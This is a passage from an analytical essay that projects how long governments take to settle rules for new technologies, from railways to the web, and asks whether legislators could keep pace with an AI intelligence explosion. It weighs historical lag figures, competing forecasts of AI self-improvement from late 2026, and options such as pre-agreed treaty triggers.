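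Two existing rules partly cover this. The European code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, deals with severe risks during development as well as after release. California requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Neither requires a lab to wait before using a new model to work on its successor.

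## Whether the trend can be extended to an intelligence explosion

The hopeful reading of the falling series is an argument in four steps:

1. Settlement lags have fallen.
2. The causes of the fall still operate.
3. An intelligence explosion is one more case of the same kind as railways or the internet.
4. Societies will therefore settle the rules for it quickly.

Institutions would adapt to an intelligence explosion quickly enough only if they settled before it ended. A three-year lag would be shorter than any in the familiar historical examples, but it would still be too long if the explosion took one year.

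The evidence supports only a narrow version of the claim that lags have fallen. The US Congress now tends to pass its first lasting law on a new technology sooner than it once did. But first responses have not sped up since about 1880, and lags in international settlement show no fall since radio. Extending the trend to an intelligence explosion therefore means extrapolating from a record of national laws, mostly American ones.

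Some causes of that fall cannot recur. Congress's lags shortened when regulation moved from the states to Washington, which can happen only once. New products also reached the public sooner, which brought their problems to legislators earlier. ChatGPT reached mass use almost at once, so later products cannot spread much faster. The one-year nuclear lag depended on state ownership, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems.

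Other causes of the shrinking lag still operate. Legislators have more laws to copy than ever, and they delegate more to agencies that can act without a new statute. Several heads of AI companies have asked for rules, as the larger broadcasters did in the 1920s. The lag could therefore keep shrinking, but probably more slowly than before.

### Working out the projection

The simplest way to extend the trend is to assume that the lag shrinks by the same proportion every year. It fell from 57 years for railways, which started in 1830, to 5 for the web, which started in 1991. That is about three and a half halvings in 161 years, or one every 46 years. For a later technology, the formula is:

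lag in years = 5 × ½^((starting year − 1991) ÷ 46)

ChatGPT came out in 2022, 31 years after the web, or about two thirds of the time the lag takes to halve. If the trend held, the lag should be 3.1 years, which puts the settlement at about the start of 2026.

New York's governor signed the state's AI law at almost exactly the projected time, but this means little because both endpoints of the projection are acts of Congress. Congress had still passed no general AI law in December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, so the projection has already missed, although not by much. The formula also underestimates the lag for the technologies in between, giving 26 years for electricity instead of the familiar 53, 21 for radio instead of 31, and 11 for nuclear energy instead of 19. If AI exceeds its projected lag by a similar factor, the American settlement will come in 2027 or 2028.

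The formula fails for print, giving a lag of more than 17,000 years instead of 260. Fitting the line from print to the web makes the lag halve every 95 years and gives a lag of four years for AI. The forecast for AI barely changes because 2022 is so close to 1991. It depends mostly on the internet's five-year lag, which is the most doubtful figure in the series.

Measuring the lag to international settlement gives a much later date. An AI treaty that took as long as the radio convention, 10 years, would arrive in 2032. One that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, counted from fission to entry into force, would arrive in 2054. The internet's international lag is still growing.

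Measuring the lag in calendar years also understates the problem if technology speeds up. The table shows how many years' worth of change, at the normal speed, would occur during each of four lags.

| Settlement lag | Normal speed | Twice normal speed | Ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As short as China's for generative AI (0.6 years) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 |
| As projected from railways and the web (3 years) | 3 | 6 | 30 |
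| As short as radio's international lag (10 years) | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| As long as from Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (23 years) | 23 | 46 | 230 |

If technical change ran at ten times its normal speed, the projected three-year lag would include about as much change as radio's 31-year lag did. To limit that change to what occurred during the internet's five-year lag, legislators would have to finish in six months.

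### A century in a decade

The tenfold speed comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which considers what would happen if AI drove a century of technical progress in ten years. To show how that would feel, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened between 1925 and 1935.

In this compressed century, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form within eight months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations,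 later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up tenfold, events would happen in the same order and only the dates would change. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would follow Hiroshima by a little over two years, with the same amount of technical change in between as in real history. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the acceleration would be uneven, because people would not think or learn ten times faster and elections would still be held every few years. They suggest imagining that the century's technology arrives at its usual pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Diplomats would still need 23 years' worth of normal waking time to agree on the treaty, and 230 years' worth of technology would arrive before they finished.

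The main reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would resemble the six historical cases is that people did both the inventing and the legislating in all of them, so the two proceeded at roughly similar speeds. Train speeds nearly tripled in the 57 years before the Interstate Commerce Act, for example, but the railways it regulated were still recognisable. Extending the trend means assuming that invention and legislation will stay roughly matched in pace, whereas in an intelligence explosion invention would outpace legislation.

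Uneven speed also makes it harder to learn from failed laws. The steamboat inspections Congress introduced in 1838 failed, and Congress replaced them 14 years later. If technology changed ten times faster and Congress still took 14 years, 140 years' worth of change would happen in that time, and the replacement might regulate a technology nobody used any more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy prove that institutions can get better at handling hazards, but not that they will improve enough, or in time, for AI.

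The case for expecting such speed rests on how fast research effort could grow. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. AI companies' computing power for running models grows about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. Once AI can do research, these two trends together would let companies run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year. When the AI contribution catches up with the human one, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it ever has.

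Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as a field matures and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects and calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. They raise this requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold, and they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

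An intelligence explosion also requires AI's improvement of AI to sustain itself, which happens only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first doubling of effort doubles performance but the next raises it by only half, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. They put the chance that the process would sustain itself at roughly even.

The wide margin makes the argument stronger than a simple extrapolation, but the argument still depends on AI replacing human researchers across most fields. Progress would be very uneven in any case, because mathematics and computer science need far fewer physical experiments than drug development and particle physics. A legislature might therefore face explosive progress in some fields and ordinary change in others.

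### Three estimates from 2013

*Regulatory lags for New Technology*, an earlier set of notes from June 2013, tried to measure how fast governments react to software and reached a similar worry from much more limited evidence. The notes distinguish regulatory delay, the time an inventor waits for permission, from regulatory lag, the time a technology operates before anyone regulates it. Lag was the relevant measure for software because software needed no permission.

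The longest estimate, about 30 years, was for computer hacking. People learned to manipulate telephone networks to make free calls, the forerunner of hacking, in the mid-1960s. Congress passed its main laws on computer crime in the mid-1980s, the Secret Service began serious enforcement in about 1990, and sentences stayed light for some years more. The lag is about 20 years to the first statutes, 25 to working enforcement, and 30 only under a strict definition of enforcement.

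For high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, the estimated lag was more than five years. The practice became possible in 1998 but stayed marginal until 2005. American regulators introduced trading pauses in 2010, and Congress had still passed no law in 2013. For self-driving cars, the estimated lag was more than six years, counted from 2005, when several vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US military's research agency. Nevada passed the first law on self-driving cars in 2011, but it barely addressed who pays after an accident.

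The notes conclude that governments respond on the timescale of political cycles. AI could therefore take off over five years or more "without any meaningful political control", especially if it made no obvious mistakes. People living through such a slow takeoff would find it as hard to govern as a sudden one.

Three cases that one person picked are weak evidence for a general rule, and two of the three lags had not ended at the time. The half-decade estimate was also too pessimistic as a forecast of first responses to AI, since China and the European Union both made rules within two years of ChatGPT's release. But the conclusion about control of a takeoff has held up better, because the rules adopted so far barely address how a lab uses its own unreleased models for research.

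The condition about obvious mistakes also matters. Visible trouble has already put AI on the political agenda. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety fears took over the public debate in September 2026 after a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher. By Sinha's count, though, similar waves of concern have arisen roughly once a year since 2023, and Congress has not passed a general AI law in response to any of them.

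### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies but draw the opposite conclusion about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a method, such as language models, from building products with it, deciding to use those products, and slowly reorganising work around them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and sort out who is liable for errors, and a more capable model does not do these things for it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of American air traffic control, which still runs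 on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

On this view, AI that improves itself would make little difference, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. Harm and benefit come when people deploy a system, so governments can act then and worry less about what happens in the lab. A settlement lag of 10 or 20 years would be uncomfortable but not disastrous, as the lag was for railways.

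Evidence on how AI has spread so far fits more than one account. In remarks to a meeting of historians in November 2026, published in *How to Think About Technology*, Lee Vinsel described people taking up generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people took it up at unprecedented speed but that its effects had yet to appear in the wider economy. This delay could mean AI is slow to change how firms work. It would also occur in the early years of a large change, since firms often lose time reorganising before they gain anything.

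The same review sets out the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Electricity could not rewire a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt itself to each workplace and solve the problems that hold up its own adoption. The historical record of slow adoption would then be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also suggests that people like the essay mainly because they would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it does not answer the essay's argument about the stages.

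A more serious difficulty is that the slow stages of adoption come after a model leaves the lab. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without having to persuade customers or satisfy a regulator. So AI could spread slowly through hospitals and law firms while AI research itself sped up a great deal, and each side would be right about a different part of the economy.

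The speed of institutional settlement will also differ between countries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that national institutions shape how societies take up AI, and that the European Union's labour protections and social security may help it absorb job losses. The lag for AI may therefore be short in some countries and long in others. That would be tolerable for employment law, but if an intelligence explosion happened inside a few labs, the lag that mattered would be the one in the countries where those labs are, chiefly the United States and China.

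### Forecasts in late 2026

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three beliefs usually held by people who expect an explosion soon: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far better than any human expert, and such systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the last two. Even if only the first two were true, lawmakers would be short of time, since they would want rules in place before such systems existed.

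In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling its shares to the public, and that it had METR black out the most useful evidence. Outsiders therefore cannot check the figure, although METR stated its uncertainty openly.

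The estimate led the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, to revise its forecasts. In August, its most bullish member gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than lose it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all the group's members thought this would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

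Lifland and colleagues based their 2027 estimate on several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, while extending what researchers report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, fitted to METR's estimate, gives February 2027. But the methods overlap a good deal, and several rely on figures from the same company. Even on its most aggressive settings, the model had also put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4 per cent. That is a reason both to expect faster progress than it had forecast and to avoid relying on its dates. Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry and may have made mistakes.

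In September, Narayanan warned against inferring an intelligence explosion from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does. AI can take over tasks without automating the whole process, and automating the process does not guarantee faster progress. AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still employ engineers and release products only moderately faster. People would keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task, so they would continue to limit the pace of progress.

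METR's estimate, which appeared six weeks later, weakens one part of this argument. Automation does seem to have sped up progress at one lab at least. But the estimate does not show that the process has become self-reinforcing, and a doubling is still far from a tenfold speed-up. Other sceptics focus on that gap. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is helping to build better AI but does not expect a fast takeoff, and Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that no explosion is imminent. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the explosion is the right thing for people worried about AI safety to argue about.

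The outcome depends more on which forecast is right than on the trend in lags. If superhuman AI research in 2027 counts as a new breakthrough, as broadcasting arguably did for radio, the formula gives a lag of 2.9 years and a settlement in about 2030. That could be more than two years after AI had overtaken the experts if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, but it would be early if Narayanan and Kapoor's is.

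### What could happen to the lag

Congress's record since 1830 is the best support for the idea that the lag will keep falling, but Congress has already taken longer than the trend projects. A sudden shock could shorten the lag, as Hiroshima did, though Hiroshima did little to speed up international settlement. Even if the lag fell exactly as projected, it would still be about two years in 2050.

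The lag can only shrink so far, because some parts of lawmaking take time for good reasons. Americans elect their House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. Most European Union laws take about a year and a half to pass, and a treaty between EU members can take two years to ratify. People accept a law they dislike partly because they had the chance to argue against it, so a parliament that skips the debate may pass a law without settling the issue.

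In an interview with MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the host asked whether Congress could sit around the clock, with members taking turns. MacAskill thought this might add some working time, but nowhere near as much as an intelligence explosion would require. The host added that Congress would probably be slow to agree even to that.

History suggests that the minimum lag is less fixed than it looks. Congress passed the Steamboat Act of 1852 within five weeks of a disaster. The lag is not projected to fall to a year and a half until about 2070, so a minimum that long does not explain why legislators are slow now. It would matter in an intelligence explosion, when 15 years' worth of change could happen in a year and a half.

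A slow legislature is less of a problem if existing rules can slow the technology. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of American nuclear power, where safety rules grew stricter until new power stations became unprofitable. No company started building one between the late 1970s and 2013. This did not require a police state, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, has stalled even without a ban.

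AI may be easier to hold back than nuclear power was in one respect, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But nuclear regulators already had the power to refuse a licence, and no American agency has that power over the training of AI models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a deliberate slowdown plausible, especially after accidents, and notes that the public tends to favour regulation. It also notes that a country acting alone would fall behind its rivals, which was a much smaller concern with nuclear power stations.

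If AI makes research ten times faster, it might do the same for government and law. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI advisers that predict the effects of a policy, and AI negotiators that are given access to both sides' secrets, find a deal, and then delete everything except the deal. Better monitoring could let governments check each other's compliance without exposing everything else they do. That would help with the hardest part of arms control, which is each side's fear that the other will cheat.

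How much time this saves depends on the steps that people still do themselves. Suppose drafting and technical negotiation take up half of the 18 months for a European law, and AI does this part ten times faster. Those nine months shrink to about one, but ministers and members of parliament still need the other nine to decide and vote, so the law takes about ten months. Even instant drafting would only reduce that to nine. If technology is changing at ten times the normal speed, ten months still brings about eight years' worth of normal change.

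Governments may not get even this benefit in time. MacAskill expects private firms to hand work to AI much sooner than governments, because officials have to follow rules on data and purchasing and voters may not accept decisions made by a machine. In early 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments can fix that sort of obstacle in advance, but they cannot do much about a dispute in which one side gains from delay. In the nuclear case, the lack of a common interest delayed the treaty more than slow drafting did.

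**Governments agree on rules beforehand.** Speed matters much less if the settlement exists before the explosion begins. Nearly all the fast laws that followed disasters came from bills or recommendations already written. The Outer Space Treaty is a precedent for settling a question before the technology arrives. It barred states from claiming the Moon in 1967, two years before anybody walked on it, and has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

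Rivals may also find it easier to agree while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a government would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the wealth and power that superintelligence brings to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. A fifth of something so large would meet most of a country's needs, while the gamble would have an 80 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing. The United States and China could therefore both gain by promising now to share, because once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make that promise.

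An agreement of this kind could take effect only when a trigger is met. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest setting the trigger at the point when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Narayanan, who doubts that an explosion is coming, thinks it would be better to regulate a closed loop in which AI builds its own successor than to limit computing power. So people who disagree about the forecast could support the same rule, and the sceptics would lose little if the trigger were never met.

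In late November 2026, without waiting for a law, Anthropic postponed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The waiting period binds only Anthropic, which can drop it whenever a competitor gets too close.

Early rules are weak because nobody yet knows what they will have to cover. Parliament's 1882 terms for electric companies fit the technology badly because they were written before it had been developed at full scale. A trigger also needs a measurement that both sides trust, and METR's trouble with redacted evidence suggests that inspectors would have to see far more than labs now let them publish. Finally, the winner has to keep its word, and the Soviet Union doubted that the United States would do so under the Baruch Plan.

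A state or company far enough ahead could impose a settlement without waiting for anyone else to ratify it. According to Sinha, President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". In the most attractive version, a country with a comfortable lead uses part of it to work on safety, slows down during the most dangerous period, and shares enough of the gains to keep its rivals from racing.

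The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted only four years. An AI lead could be even shorter, since Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher. Even if the lead held, it might not produce a settlement, because rivals who obey only when they cannot resist have not accepted the leader's rules. They would have good reason to overturn the arrangement as soon as they could, or to try to prevent it by attacking before the leader became too strong.
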